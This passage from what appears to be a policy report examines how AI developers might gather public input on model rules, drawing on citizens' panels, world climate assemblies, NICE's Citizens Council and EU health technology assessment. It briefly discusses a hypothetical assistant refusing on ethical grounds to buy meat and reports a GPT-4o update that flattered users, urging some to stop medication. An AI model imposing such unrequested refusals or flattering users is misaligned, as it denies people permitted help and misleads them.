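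A panel that ranks ordinary model replies is limited by this gap, because its members can only choose from the replies they see. On average, a set of four ordinary replies from one model had a 15 per cent chance of including one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked the model for four replies representing diverse values, the chance rose to 60 per cent. Deliberately varied replies from a single model were also much better for teaching a model about people's differing preferences than ordinary replies from 21 models.

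This last result should worry supporters of separate panels, because adding similar sources adds little variety, and a single source can provide a lot of variety if its organisers plan for it.

### Whether separate panels agree

There is little direct evidence on how often separate panels would reach the same conclusion, but one British project put the same question to two. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 to consider how much accuracy an AI system should give up so that people can understand its decisions. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. They shared no members but followed the same process so that the researchers could compare them.

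Juries this small can disagree by chance. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would choose accuracy and 40 per cent explanation, and each juror votes independently. Two juries of 18 would reach opposite majorities about one time in five, while two panels of 500 would almost never do so. A developer that sees two small panels disagree should not conclude that people in the two places want different things.

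Agreement between two such juries would also be hard to interpret. The same contractor ran both, in partnership with the Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, and the same three people checked the materials for bias. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports that the Jefferson Center also provided the lead facilitator for a set of juries on medical data. Repeating an exercise with the same organisers tests whether a different draw of participants changes the answer, but it can't reveal a slant in the briefing, which would affect both juries equally.

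A better test would be to give two unrelated organisers the same remit, such as when an agent should ask before paying. Each would write its own briefing and recruit participants through a different firm. If the results differed by more than sampling error, developers would know that the choice of organiser matters. Six developers could run this test together for the price of two panels before deciding whether to pay for six.

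### Publishing the spread of opinion

Supporters of a shared body can reply that it doesn't have to issue a single verdict. It could report how opinion divides, or write several defaults for people with different preferences, which would fit the Industry-Wide Forum's finding that participants wanted culturally adapted agents. An average can mislead. If half of a panel wants approval for every payment and half wants it only above $200, the average limit is $100, which nobody asked for. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model that maximises average preference may suit no one in particular. Where people with a real stake continue to disagree, they suggest preserving several positions, adapting to the user's context or starting a participatory process.

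Offering several defaults leaves the developer with more to decide. It has to choose which one a new user gets, which matters a great deal if most users never open the settings. It also has to decide whether the agent should ask about preferences or guess them from language and location. If only 3 per cent of people want a certain rule, someone must decide whether that is enough to justify building it. And if a couple with a joint account choose different defaults, the agent needs a way to decide whose applies.

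These are also questions of value, so a body that publishes only percentages gives some of its influence back to the companies. Six developers could cite the same report to support six different rules. The body could prevent some of this by asking its participants the follow-up questions, including which rule they would accept if their favourite were not the default.

The reply deals well with disagreement but not with omissions. If the briefing never mentions rent payments that fail at night, none of the published positions will reflect them, however many there are. To catch such omissions, a shared body could split its participants at random into two halves and give each half a briefing written by a different team, with the second team looking for consequences the first had missed. The body would still recruit only once, and an extra briefing costs far less than five extra panels. If the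 two halves reached different conclusions, developers would learn that the answer depends on what participants are told beforehand.

### Sorting questions by layer

Developers can use different arrangements for different questions. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) divides systems that rely on general-purpose models into three layers. The foundation is the base model, which serves every use. The subfloor is the shared data, tools and rules for one field, such as health care. The surface is a particular product.

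They argue that participation at the level of the foundation model is limited, because the companies that own the models have little incentive to share control and participants have to think about every possible use at once. A teacher may find it hard to say whether respect matters more than clarity for an AI model in general, but will have plenty to say about a classroom tutoring tool. In their health example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects and identify the main risks of automatic note-taking. A clinic can then rely on that work and concentrate on whether its own patients want the tool.

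The six-developer example suggests a way to decide which layer a question belongs to. It belongs in a common floor if one permissive developer can do most of the damage, particularly to people who never chose the product. It belongs to a field or a product if the main danger is a rule that suits some users badly, because different rules give those users alternatives. By this test, three familiar questions each have parts that belong to different layers.

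| Question | Common floor | Field of use | Single product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before payments | Never exceed a limit that the user has set, and keep a record the user can check | Which payments need approval in groceries, rent, medicine or company purchasing | The default limit and the design of the approval screen |
| Sexual content | Nothing sexual involving children, no sexual images of real people without consent, and adequate age checks | How explicit a health adviser, a school tutor or a companion chatbot may be | Whether to offer erotica to adults who ask for it |
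| Political persuasion | No false information about voting, no impersonation of real people, and limits on mass tailored messages | What campaign, news and teaching tools may do under national election law | Whether the product writes political advocacy at all |

Most of the payment question should be settled separately for each field and product. A panel on rent should hear from tenants, landlords and banks, whom a panel on groceries wouldn't need. A company that makes an agent for blind users should test its approval step with blind users instead of adopting a national average. The minimum that applies everywhere can be short, because it only has to guarantee that the agent follows the user's own instructions.

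Questions about sexual content divide more clearly into those that need a common answer and those that don't. A panel has little to add on the abuse of children, which the law in many countries already covers. Age checks should be part of the common minimum because a developer that skips them could attract young users from those that don't. The case for a common rule on erotica for adults is much weaker. People who object can avoid it, and views vary with religion and upbringing, so a single rule would override many people's views for little benefit. A panel on companion chatbots could take up emotional reliance, which OpenAI's participants did not consider.

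Political persuasion is the hardest of the three because leaving the rules to each developer and setting a common rule can both do serious harm. A campaign needs only one permissive model to mislead voters, and those voters may never have used an AI product, so they can't protect themselves by switching. But a mistaken common rule would restrict every campaign at once, and a body that wrote such rules for all developers would attract people who wanted to bias them. A common minimum should therefore cover conduct, such as lying about the date of an election, but not opinions.

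Tailored messages are the hardest item, since many of OpenAI's participants wanted them and the company refused. One developer's refusal achieves little if a rival allows them. The question therefore suits a shared exercise, and two competing briefings on it would be worth the extra cost.

Common answers are most valuable in the floor, but Suresh and colleagues expect participation to work worst there. Developers could ease this problem by drawing the floor's rules from panels in separate fields. Panels on rent, groceries and company purchasing would each judge concrete cases, and a rule that all of them reached separately would become a candidate for the floor. A shared panel could then test that rule on cases from other fields. European countries already divide decisions about some new medicines by layer, assessing the clinical evidence jointly and judging the medicines' value nationally.

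Whether a question needs the same answer everywhere can also change over time. When a practice is new and its mistakes are easy to reverse, different rules at different developers will produce evidence about which works best. If one rule clearly prevents harm, or one developer's lax rule starts to hurt people who aren't its customers, developers have good reason to adopt a common rule. Any common rule should have a review date, because once every developer follows it, nobody can compare products to see whether a different rule would work better.

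## Choosing the public: national, international or local

A rule that every AI developer follows affects people in almost every country, including many who have never used an AI product. Whoever convenes a panel on such a rule must decide which of these people to ask. The main options are residents of the developer's country, the product's users, and everyone the product affects.

### Three possible publics

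Consulting the public in the developer's own country is the most practical choice. Organisers can recruit a national sample, as Anthropic did with Americans in 2023, and work in one or two languages. The country's legislature and courts also have power over the company, so voters can press for a law if the company ignores them. But most of the people affected by a widely used model have no vote there. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and its residents are poorly placed to decide how an agent should handle an Indian family's shared bank account.

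Users know a model's faults from experience, and the developer can reach them cheaply. Landemore points out that AI companies have two-way contact with more of humanity than any government or broadcaster has ever had. But AI also affects people who don't use it themselves. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the examples of patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taking tool and applicants whose bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The applicant has more to lose than the bank, which is the user. Consulting only current users also leaves out people who gave up on a product because it served them badly.

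Landemore accepts that a text based only on users' views would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. This precedent offers limited reassurance, because women had to campaign for decades to get the vote. People left out of an AI consultation would need a comparable way to force their inclusion.

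Including everyone affected seems fairest for a model whose effects cross borders, but a popular model affects nearly everyone slightly and some people severely. If everyone counts equally, a call-centre worker who loses a job to an AI agent has no more say than a customer who saves two minutes. The evaluation *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) raises an alternative principle, that the people most deeply affected should have the most say. Someone would then have to judge who those people are, and would gain a lot of influence over the result.

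The right public depends partly on the question. Users can reasonably choose an agent's default spending limit, since a bad limit mostly affects them. For a rule on mass political messages, the voters who would receive them should also have a say.

### Seats in a world assembly

Suppose a standing body allocates the 500 seats of a world assembly by population. Each seat then represents 0.2 per cent of humanity, or about 16 million people. The table uses 2020 population shares from Curato and colleagues. Landemore's totals for AI products are not split by country, so the user shares are invented. They describe a hypothetical product that is popular in the United States and unavailable in China.

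| Country | Share of world population | Seats by population | Invented share of users | Seats by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.20% | 91 | 0% | 0 |
| India | 17.77% | 89 | 15% | 75 |
| United States | 4.26% | 21 | 20% | 100 |
| Nigeria | 2.64% | 13 | 1% | 5 |
| Germany | 1.05% | 5 | 3% | 15 |

Allocating seats by number of users would give Americans almost five times as many seats and leave China with none. It would also let a company's sales strategy change the assembly's makeup, since giving Indians a free year's subscription would soon bring India more seats. If six developers shared an assembly, they would have to decide whether to count someone who uses three of their products once or three times.

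Choosing a formula for allocating seats involves judging whether to treat people or countries equally. Allocating by population treats individuals equally but leaves small countries without a seat. A country needs nearly 8 million people before its share of a 500-seat body rounds up to one. The body could instead give one seat to each of the 193 members of the United Nations and divide the other 307 by population. India would then have about 56 seats and the United States 14, but Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would have over 2,000 times as many seats per person as India.

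### Small groups that a lottery misses

Random selection can leave out a small group without anyone intending it. If a group forms a share p of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of its members is

(1 − p)^n

If a group forms 0.1 per cent of the population, the chance that a random sample includes none of its members is about 61 per cent with 500 people and 5 per cent with 3,000. Worldwide, such a group would have nearly 8 million members.

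Dividing the 3,000 people among six panels of 500 does not change this result. Each panel has a 61 per cent chance of missing the group, so the chance that all six miss it is 0.61^6, again about 5 per cent. However, a group member on one developer's panel may help only that developer, unless the six developers pool their records.

A recruitment filter that all the panels share matters much more. In a country where most people read English, an English-reading requirement like OpenAI's might remove nine in ten of the group's members but hardly anyone else. The group would then make up only about 0.01 per cent of the people organisers can recruit, and the chance that none of the 3,000 places goes to a member would rise to 74 per cent. If the filter removed the whole group, adding panels would not help.

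Even without a filter, 3,000 people would include only about three members of the group. If the 3,000 deliberate in panels of ten, at least 297 of the 300 panels will include none of those three. Organisers who know that a rule affects a particular small group should recruit its members separately and report their answers separately, so that the extra recruits don't distort the overall percentages.

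### What makes the input legitimate

A body's input needs more than a well-chosen sample to be legitimate. Participants also need equal standing, so that a farmer's objection gets the same hearing as a professor's. They need good information, including the strongest argument against each option, and they need to reason from it. The body must be independent of anyone who benefits from a particular answer. People affected by a rule also need a way to contest it, whether or not they served on the panel.

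Developers' panels have mostly neglected this last condition. Dai and colleagues argue that consent to be governed must be continuous and revocable, so public input cannot end when a model goes on sale. They propose that an organisation collect reports of harm from the people a system affects, look for patterns, and decide beforehand which patterns will lead to action. The United States already does this for vaccines. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the reports helped show that they were concentrated in younger men.

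Informal complaints have already led a developer to withdraw an update. In April 2025, users reported that a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. But this fault affected all kinds of users and was easy to illustrate in a funny or alarming post. Reports of a fault that affects only blind users are less likely to spread online.

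A formal reporting channel could identify groups that a lottery misses. If a product has 100 million users, a group making up 0.1 per cent of them has 100,000 members, who could send in many reports even if a panel of 500 included none of them. The reports would not show how common a problem is, because people who complain are not typical and some of those affected, such as a rejected loan applicant, may not know that an algorithm made the decision. A standing body could still use the reports to decide which rules a new panel should reconsider.

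### Whether advice is enough

An advisory panel can meet the conditions of equal standing and informed reasoning as well as a binding panel can. It can also be independent, if someone other than the developer pays for it and sets its questions. But it cannot guarantee that a successful challenge will change anything, because the developer still controls the rule.

How serious this is depends on why a developer needs public input. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values. Nobody can prove which rules are right, so a developer has no proof to show critics of the rules it adopts. They call this a "justificatory gap". Supporters of public input hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say.

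One argument for public input is that it produces better rules, perhaps because people know what is good for them better than experts do. Advice is enough for this, since a good suggestion can improve a rule even if the developer was free to ignore it. But the argument still needs evidence that the public does better than experts would.

Supporters sometimes rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Panel members who read the same briefing and discuss it together don't judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum add that a large group of experts could invoke the same theorem. They also say that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the disagreement that motivated public input.

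The other argument is that a developer's rules may coerce people who never accepted them. Suppose an AI personal assistant refuses, on ethical grounds, to buy meat. Steingrüber and Baum argue that supporters of public input must show that such a rule can coerce users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rules written by experts could not avoid it.

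The refusal is coercive if that assistant is the normal way to buy food and avoiding it is difficult, but not if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop. The more developers adopt a shared body's answer, the fewer alternatives users have, and the more justification the answer needs. One company's advisory panel may need very little justification, while a body whose advice all six developers follow could create the coercion that public input is supposed to justify.

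A panel's non-binding advice is a weak justification for coercing users. If a panel says that assistants should buy any legal food and the developer blocks meat anyway, the developer can't tell a user that the public agreed. A developer that follows the advice can truthfully say so, but it could still change the rule next month. The developer could largely fix this by committing in advance to follow the panel's answer, or to depart from it only for published reasons.

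Someone has to justify the procedure of a binding process, including whether seats are allocated by population or by users, and a further vote on the procedure would need its own rules. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator" that is too vague to guide a model, so whoever fills in the details would again be imposing values.

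Experts can also handle disagreement without a vote. One way is to give each moral view a probability, score every option under each view, and choose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Suppose an expert gives 70 per cent to a view based on convenience and 30 per cent to one based on control. An agent that asks before paying scores 6 under the first view and 9 under the second, while one that doesn't ask scores 8 and 1. The agent that asks has the higher average, 6.9 to 5.9, even though it scores lower under the more probable view.

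But the result depends on the figures of 70 and 30, and a citizen could fairly ask where they came from. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies and models that are too alike. For instance, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any it missed. This seems sensible for a shared body, provided the public can see and reject the additions.

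### World Wide Views

The organisers of two projects have tried to consult the world's public about climate change, using quite different methods. The first was World Wide Views on Global Warming, whose *A Clear Message from World Citizens to COP15* (2009) reports that panels totalling 4,400 people in 38 countries answered the same 12 questions on 26 September 2009. The United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen was later that year, and about 90 per cent said a global agreement there was urgent. According to SCNAT's *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming*, 89 per cent wanted the richer countries to cut their emissions by at least 25 to 40 per cent in the short term.

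Blue (2015), in *Public Participation and Climate Governance*, describes how the day worked. Participants had received an information booklet from the Danish Board of Technology, which organised the event. They watched short videos, talked in groups of eight to ten with a facilitator, and voted on multiple-choice questions. In a final session, they wrote and voted on their own recommendations. Holding separate national meetings kept the cost down, and asking identical questions made it easy to compare answers between countries.

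The organisers repeated the exercise on 6 June 2015, before the Paris summit, with 97 debates in 76 countries, according to UN CC:Learn's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015). This time there were 30 questions. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, counted 13 participating islands. Each had about 100 participants, far more than it would have had if seats were allocated by population.

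Blue's main criticism is that participants chose from options they had no part in creating. About half of the booklet explained climate science, and the rest covered treaties, ways to share out emission cuts, and financial and technological solutions. In Blue's view, this limited the discussion to controlling emissions by technical and market means. World Wide Views on Global Warming says that partners in the participating countries developed the booklet together, and that a scientific board and focus groups in several parts of the world checked it. Those checks could catch errors and confusing wording, but were less likely to reveal a missing option. The recommendations from the final session partly remedied this, but they differed from country to country and so were harder to compare than votes.

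Recruitment was also uneven. Goldschmidt and Scheel (2016) surveyed participants at 18 of the 97 sites in 2015 for the *World Wide Views Initiative Evaluation Report*. Age looked well balanced across the sample, but some sites had no older people. They also warn that 100 people are far too few to represent a country of millions. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so many apparent differences between countries could be chance.

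The event made participants more confident in their own opinions, consistently across countries. But participants also said their discussions sometimes lacked relevant scientific information, so Goldschmidt and Scheel suspect some overconfidence. Many also said that the voting results left out essential points from their discussions. An AI developer that received only the votes would miss such points too. For example, it could learn that 70 per cent of a panel wanted approval screens without learning that a blind participant had explained why they were hard to use.

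The effect on policy is hard to detect. The participants' votes did not bind any government. The Danish Board sent its 2009 report to the national delegations, but the Copenhagen summit ended in a non-binding accord.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The civil society bodies that organised the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis chose in-depth deliberation over a larger number of participants. They recruited about 100 people to discuss how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". The participants deliberated online for 68 hours, in 20 sessions between October and December 2021.

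Curato and colleagues describe how the Global Assembly chose its members. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map at random, weighted by population, which gave China and India 18 places each and the United States five. A local organisation near each point then found four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one. The result closely matched the world's population on sex, age and education. But the 100 points fell in only 49 countries and missed places that climate change hits hard, such as Haiti and the Pacific islands. In the Global Assembly's executive summary (2022), one member, the Indian farmer Mulki Devi, argued that "we who suffer the most" should have a place in climate decisions.

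The local organisations were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from their own staff. Lockdowns, crime and lack of time made this difficult, and some turned to friends or colleagues. One organiser in Latin America considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. These decisions were reasonable, but they favoured people with links to civil society groups. The same bias could have arisen in many countries at once, and the final balance of age and sex would not show it.

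A committee of nine experts advised on the question and chose much of the evidence. It concentrated on what people could do within five years, so it set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. It also paid more attention to reducing emissions than to coping with the damage. Curato and colleagues found that the members' discussions had much the same gaps. About a third of the members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis, but nobody said so in the discussions the evaluators studied. The evaluators think the experts' framing may partly explain why some views were missing. Many members also saw the assembly as a classroom and the facilitator as its teacher, which would have discouraged them from challenging the evidence.

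The assembly got some attention at COP26, the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General endorsed it, and it appeared at seven events around the negotiations. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced policy, and most of the members they surveyed did not feel that world leaders had addressed the issues that mattered to them. Timing was part of the problem. The Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021) shows that members approved an interim version two days before its presentation at the summit, and the final text only in December, after the summit had closed. The evaluation is candid even though its lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

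A panel on AI could avoid some of these problems by finishing before the developer starts to revise its behaviour document, and by letting participants call their own experts. Participants could also choose part of the agenda. Curato and colleagues recommend this for future assemblies but do not specify how to do it worldwide.

### The case for local engagement

Verhulst and Chwalisz cite this assembly, which they date to 2022, as a reason to consult people locally. Their paper comes from DemocracyNext, a foundation Chwalisz set up to promote citizens' assemblies. They object that nobody can enforce a global assembly's conclusions and that its statements tend to be too broad. They also argue that local people know how an AI system affects their own schools and hospitals, and are more likely to trust a process they can watch. A local authority can also act on the result. For example, a university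 that asks its students and teachers how they should use generative AI can adopt the answer for the next term.

Local panels are also better at including minorities who live close together. A group that forms 0.1 per cent of a country may make up a tenth of one town. A national panel of 500 would probably miss the group, but a panel of 50 in that town would include someone from it more than 99 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears for groups whose members live far apart, such as people with a rare disability.

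Supporters of a global assembly accept that it has no enforcement power. Landemore cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that an unenforceable text can still have influence, and adds that a global consultation can report regional differences instead of averaging them. She expects, for instance, that many people in the West will stress individual privacy, while many in Africa and India will stress national control of data and economic development. In the foreword to Curato and colleagues' evaluation, the political theorist John Dryzek says that critics should compare the Global Assembly with existing alternatives, such as the UN's "haphazard" consultations on its 2015 development goals. *Where next for global climate deliberation* explores a permanent role for such assemblies, partly to counter vested interests.

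Scale only partly explains the broad statements that global panels are criticised for. The Global Assembly's expert committee chose a broad question because it wanted moral guidance and thought that citizens could not write detailed policy. A global panel could give a much more specific answer to a narrower question, such as when an AI agent must ask before paying for something.

The enforcement objection is stronger, but it applies to local panels too. A city can decide which AI tools its hospitals buy and how staff use them. It can't rewrite the behaviour document of a company on another continent, and the company may not care about losing one city as a customer. Local panels therefore have real power over how AI is used locally, but little over the minimum rules for a model that everyone uses.

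Verhulst and Chwalisz favour several layers of governance, with global decisions drawing on local ones. For AI, this could be a federated network in which every local panel answers a few common questions as well as its own. Each city would act on its panel's local answers, and a standing body would pass the common answers to developers that had promised to respond. Each panel should also be able to add a question for the others, since otherwise whoever writes the common list will decide what the whole network can discuss.

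## What health technology assessment shows

Health systems have tried two arrangements similar to those open to AI developers. England had a standing citizens' panel whose views on values applied to every company's medicines. The European Union now assesses the clinical evidence on some medicines once for all its members, and each country then decides what those medicines are worth.

### How an assessment works

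Health technology assessment (HTA) is the public evaluation of medicines, devices and other treatments to decide whether a health system should pay for them. A regulator has usually already considered whether a company may sell the medicine. Assessors compare it with the treatments patients already receive, and a committee then judges whether the extra benefit is worth the extra cost. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) lists nine domains. Four are clinical and include relative safety and effectiveness, while the other five cover costs and ethical, organisational, social and legal questions.

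England's HTA body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Its independent committees study the clinical and economic evidence and hear from patients, carers and clinical experts, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *NICE raises cost-effectiveness thresholds to boost UK pharma innovation*. When a committee recommends a medicine, the NHS has to fund it.

Committees need a way to compare a drug that extends life with one that relieves pain. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is the number of years a patient lives multiplied by a score for quality of life. A year in perfect health counts as 1, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5.

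| | Existing treatment | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Quality of life | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| QALYs | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost | £12,000 | £60,000 | £48,000 |

The committee looks at the cost of each extra QALY:

(new cost − old cost) ÷ (new QALYs − old QALYs)

For this drug, the cost per quality-adjusted life year gained is £48,000 ÷ 1.5, or £32,000. Until 2026, NICE generally regarded £20,000 to £30,000 as good value, so a committee would have needed a special reason to recommend the drug. NICE points out that people often misread this range as a limit on what the NHS can spend on one patient in a year.

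The calculation contains value judgements, although it looks technical. It treats ten extra years for one person as equal to one extra year for each of ten people, and no clinical trial can show whether that is right. Culyer (2009), a health economist who helped invent a forerunner of the QALY, warns that such a formula conceals conclusions people have already reached. Culyer wants formulas to aid a committee's discussion, not replace it.

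### NICE's Citizens Council

NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002. In the introduction to a 2008 Council report, NICE said that it and its advisers were qualified to make scientific judgements but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on the NHS and its patients. An AI developer's engineers are in much the same position, as they are qualified to make technical judgements but have no special legitimacy to impose their own values on users.

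The Council's 30 members served for three years, and a third left each year. NICE wanted ordinary people with no links to the NHS. An outside company advertised for applicants, then used random selection and telephone interviews to find a cross-section of the population, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). This was a weaker form of sortition than inviting people at random, because everyone in the pool had answered an advertisement.

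NICE decided what to ask its Citizens Council. The first question was about clinical need, and later ones concerned patients' age, the severity of disease, incentives for healthy behaviour, and the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016), written by NICE's chair at the time, explains that most topics came from NICE's own advisory bodies, which ran into questions of value while writing guidance. This kept the questions practical, but the Council was unlikely to be asked about a practice that troubled patients and not committees.

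By 2016 the Council was meeting once a year for two days, with public observers. Members heard from experts with opposing views, worked through exercises and gave their conclusions for a report. NICE invited public comments on the report, and its board then decided how to use the findings. The Council was therefore advisory, and it never judged an individual medicine. But its conclusions contributed to *Social Value Judgements*, a document of principles for all of NICE's committees. Drug companies could not opt out of those principles or set up a more favourable panel of their own, which makes the Council the closest precedent for a standing body that serves many AI developers.

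### From the Council's view on age to a committee's rule

One early question was whether NICE should favour patients of certain ages. Culyer quotes the Council's reply, in which 22 members "felt very strongly" that the social roles people tend to fill at certain ages, such as raising young children, should not make NICE more generous to those age groups.

The later principles are consistent with this. The seventh in Haslam's list allows NICE to restrict a treatment to one group, such as people over a certain age, only if there is clear evidence that it works better in that group, a legal requirement, or another reason to do with fairness to society as a whole. Under NICE's 2008 methods guide, committees also had to give every extra QALY the same weight, whoever received it. Two QALYs for a 35-year-old parent would therefore count the same as two for a 75-year-old pensioner.

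The Council had rejected social roles as a reason for favouring an age group. The methods guide went further and excluded every personal characteristic, while the seventh principle allowed unspecified reasons of fairness. NICE's staff and board had to choose between such versions. Culyer calls the Council's wording somewhat ambiguous, and presents its view alongside the equal-weight rule without claiming that one led to the other. The Council probably had some influence, but NICE had other sources too. Shah, Cookson and colleagues, in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, describe how NICE built its principles case by case from its committees' experience. They found its judgements on equity less specific and systematic than those on cost-effectiveness.

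Weighting every QALY equally can also favour younger patients. A cure might give a 30-year-old 40 QALYs and a 75-year-old only 8, so the same price could look like good value only for the younger patient. A panel that has said age should not matter may never notice this. Similarly, a panel on AI agents could decide that agents should treat all users alike, then approve a confirmation screen that takes blind users five times as long to complete as sighted users.

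### What independent evaluators found

Researchers followed the Council's first four meetings, from 2002 to 2004, and published the results in a 2006 book, *Citizens at the Centre*. They observed the meetings, interviewed members and analysed transcripts of the video recordings. One chapter, *Better by design?*, describes how the organisers changed the session types and facilitation style after the first meeting, partly in response to the researchers' feedback.

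Another chapter, *Reactions, reflections and reworkings*, reports that members deliberated noticeably more after the changes, although important challenges remained. The new design may have caused the increase, but members were also gaining practice, and no second council kept the old format for comparison.

NICE worried that members who learnt too much about health policy would stop thinking like ordinary citizens, so before the fourth meeting it drew lots to replace ten of them. A standing body on AI would also have to decide when to replace members, since they need time to learn how agents work but may come to see the subject as developers do.

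*Reframing citizen deliberation*, a later chapter, gives a mixed overall verdict. Members enjoyed the work, and several looked for other ways to take part in public life. NICE was at first unsure what to do with the reports but found uses for all four. However, the researchers thought the reports would disappoint anyone who wanted an account of ordinary people's values, reconciled through reasoning. That weakness would matter even more to a developer such as Anthropic, which trains Claude on reasons as well as rules.

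The reports may have improved. Haslam quotes a NICE research director who valued the 2014 report because members expressed their conclusions in their own words instead of academic terminology. But this is the client's opinion, and no independent team studied the later meetings as closely.

### How the Council ended

The Council met four times in its first 19 months. By the 2010s its reports appeared about 16 months apart, and the last one that NICE lists is dated November 2015. NICE's reasons for stopping are unclear. Because NICE set the questions and called the meetings, the Council could end if NICE just stopped asking it questions.

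NICE then replaced *Social Value Judgements*, the document that contained the Council's conclusions, with a new statement of principles in January 2020. The new statement reused much of the old content, even though NICE's methods had changed considerably since 2008. Some of the Council's influence may survive in that text, but there is no permanent public body to say whether it still agrees with it.

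NICE now commissions separate public dialogues, called NICE Listens. In October and November 2021, a research agency held workshops with 28 people on how NICE should respond to health inequalities. Another dialogue was about how much extra weight to give treatments for severe diseases. The Social Agency ran its four workshops and used Lego bricks to show that money spent on one treatment is not available for another.

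In January 2008, NICE asked the Citizens Council whether committees should take the severity of a disease into account and, if so, how. A group of 30 can settle the principle, but a committee also needs a numerical weight. If QALYs for a severe disease counted 1.2 times, the drug in the example would produce 1.8 weighted QALYs instead of 1.5, and its cost per QALY would fall from £32,000 to about £26,700. *Questions from the public* (NICE, 2026) reports that NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger survey, building on the workshops, to help set such weights.

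This sequence suits AI developers quite well. A small deliberative group could identify what matters for payments, such as the sum, the recipient and how easily the user can reverse a mistake. A survey of several thousand people could then estimate how much weight each consideration should carry. Separate dialogues also let organisers recruit different people for different subjects. But the sponsor can decline to hold a dialogue on an awkward question, and a new group has no standing to ask what happened to the last group's advice.

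### Shared evidence and national judgements

In the European Union, national HTA bodies used to assess the same medicine separately, often at about the same time. They had cooperated voluntarily on joint assessments, but the EU concluded that this cooperation was inefficient and that countries made little use of the results. The 2021 Regulation made the joint work permanent and compulsory. It has covered new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, since 12 January 2025, and will extend to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and most other new medicines in 2030.

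National bodies first agree on which patients and outcomes each joint clinical assessment will cover and which existing treatments the new one will be compared with. The company then submits its evidence once for the whole Union. Assessors from two countries write the report, and patients and clinical experts can comment on the draft. The company may point out factual errors or confidential information but may not comment on the results.

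The joint report describes how well the medicine works compared with the alternatives, and how certain the evidence is. The Regulation forbids it to include "any value judgement" or a conclusion about the medicine's overall clinical added value. Each country must consider the report and attach it to its own assessment, but remains free to draw its own conclusions and negotiate its own price. Within 30 days of finishing its assessment, the country must tell the others how it used the joint report.

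AI developers could accept a similar duty without giving up any power over their models. The Industry-Wide Forum had no such duty. Europe's earlier voluntary cooperation suggests that publishing a shared result is not enough to make organisations use it.

But it is difficult to keep values out of the shared report. A study that measures tumour size but not pain already makes tumour size more visible. The Regulation is meant to reduce this problem by requiring a scope broad enough for every country's needs, so that no country has to accept another's choice of outcomes. *Social Value Judgements* relied on a similar separation between facts and values. *Exorcising the Positivist Ghost in the Priority-Setting Machine* traces NICE's use of the phrase "social value judgements" to a period when welfare economics was influenced by logical positivism, a philosophy that sharply separated the two.

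### The first joint assessments

By late June 2026, national bodies had started 18 joint assessments, completed one and discontinued three, according to Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026). CEORL-HNS's *Health Technology Assessment* reports a plan to begin about 50 assessments of medicines in 2026 alone, so this was a slow start. Two more reports had appeared by mid-July, when the Beneluxa Initiative welcomed the first three in its *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports* (2026).

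The first joint clinical assessment concerned tovorafenib, a drug for a type of brain tumour in children. The company was allowed to sell it from 20 April, and the European Commission published its *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026) on 9 June. The main trial had no comparison group, and the only comparative results used separate studies to compare the drug with one existing combination of medicines. The assessors warned of "a number of major uncertainties", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes first joint clinical assessment on tovorafenib*. National bodies had asked for eight comparisons, and Toumi, Strycharz-Angrekca and colleagues examine how these were reduced to one in *From Eight PICOs to One*.

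A shared assessment cannot supply evidence that nobody collected, but with this one all the countries learned of the gap at once, so none had to find it separately. But if the assessors had wrongly accepted the one comparison, every country would have started from the same mistake. The Regulation offers some protection against this, since national bodies can run further analyses of their own and the report can record scientific disagreement.

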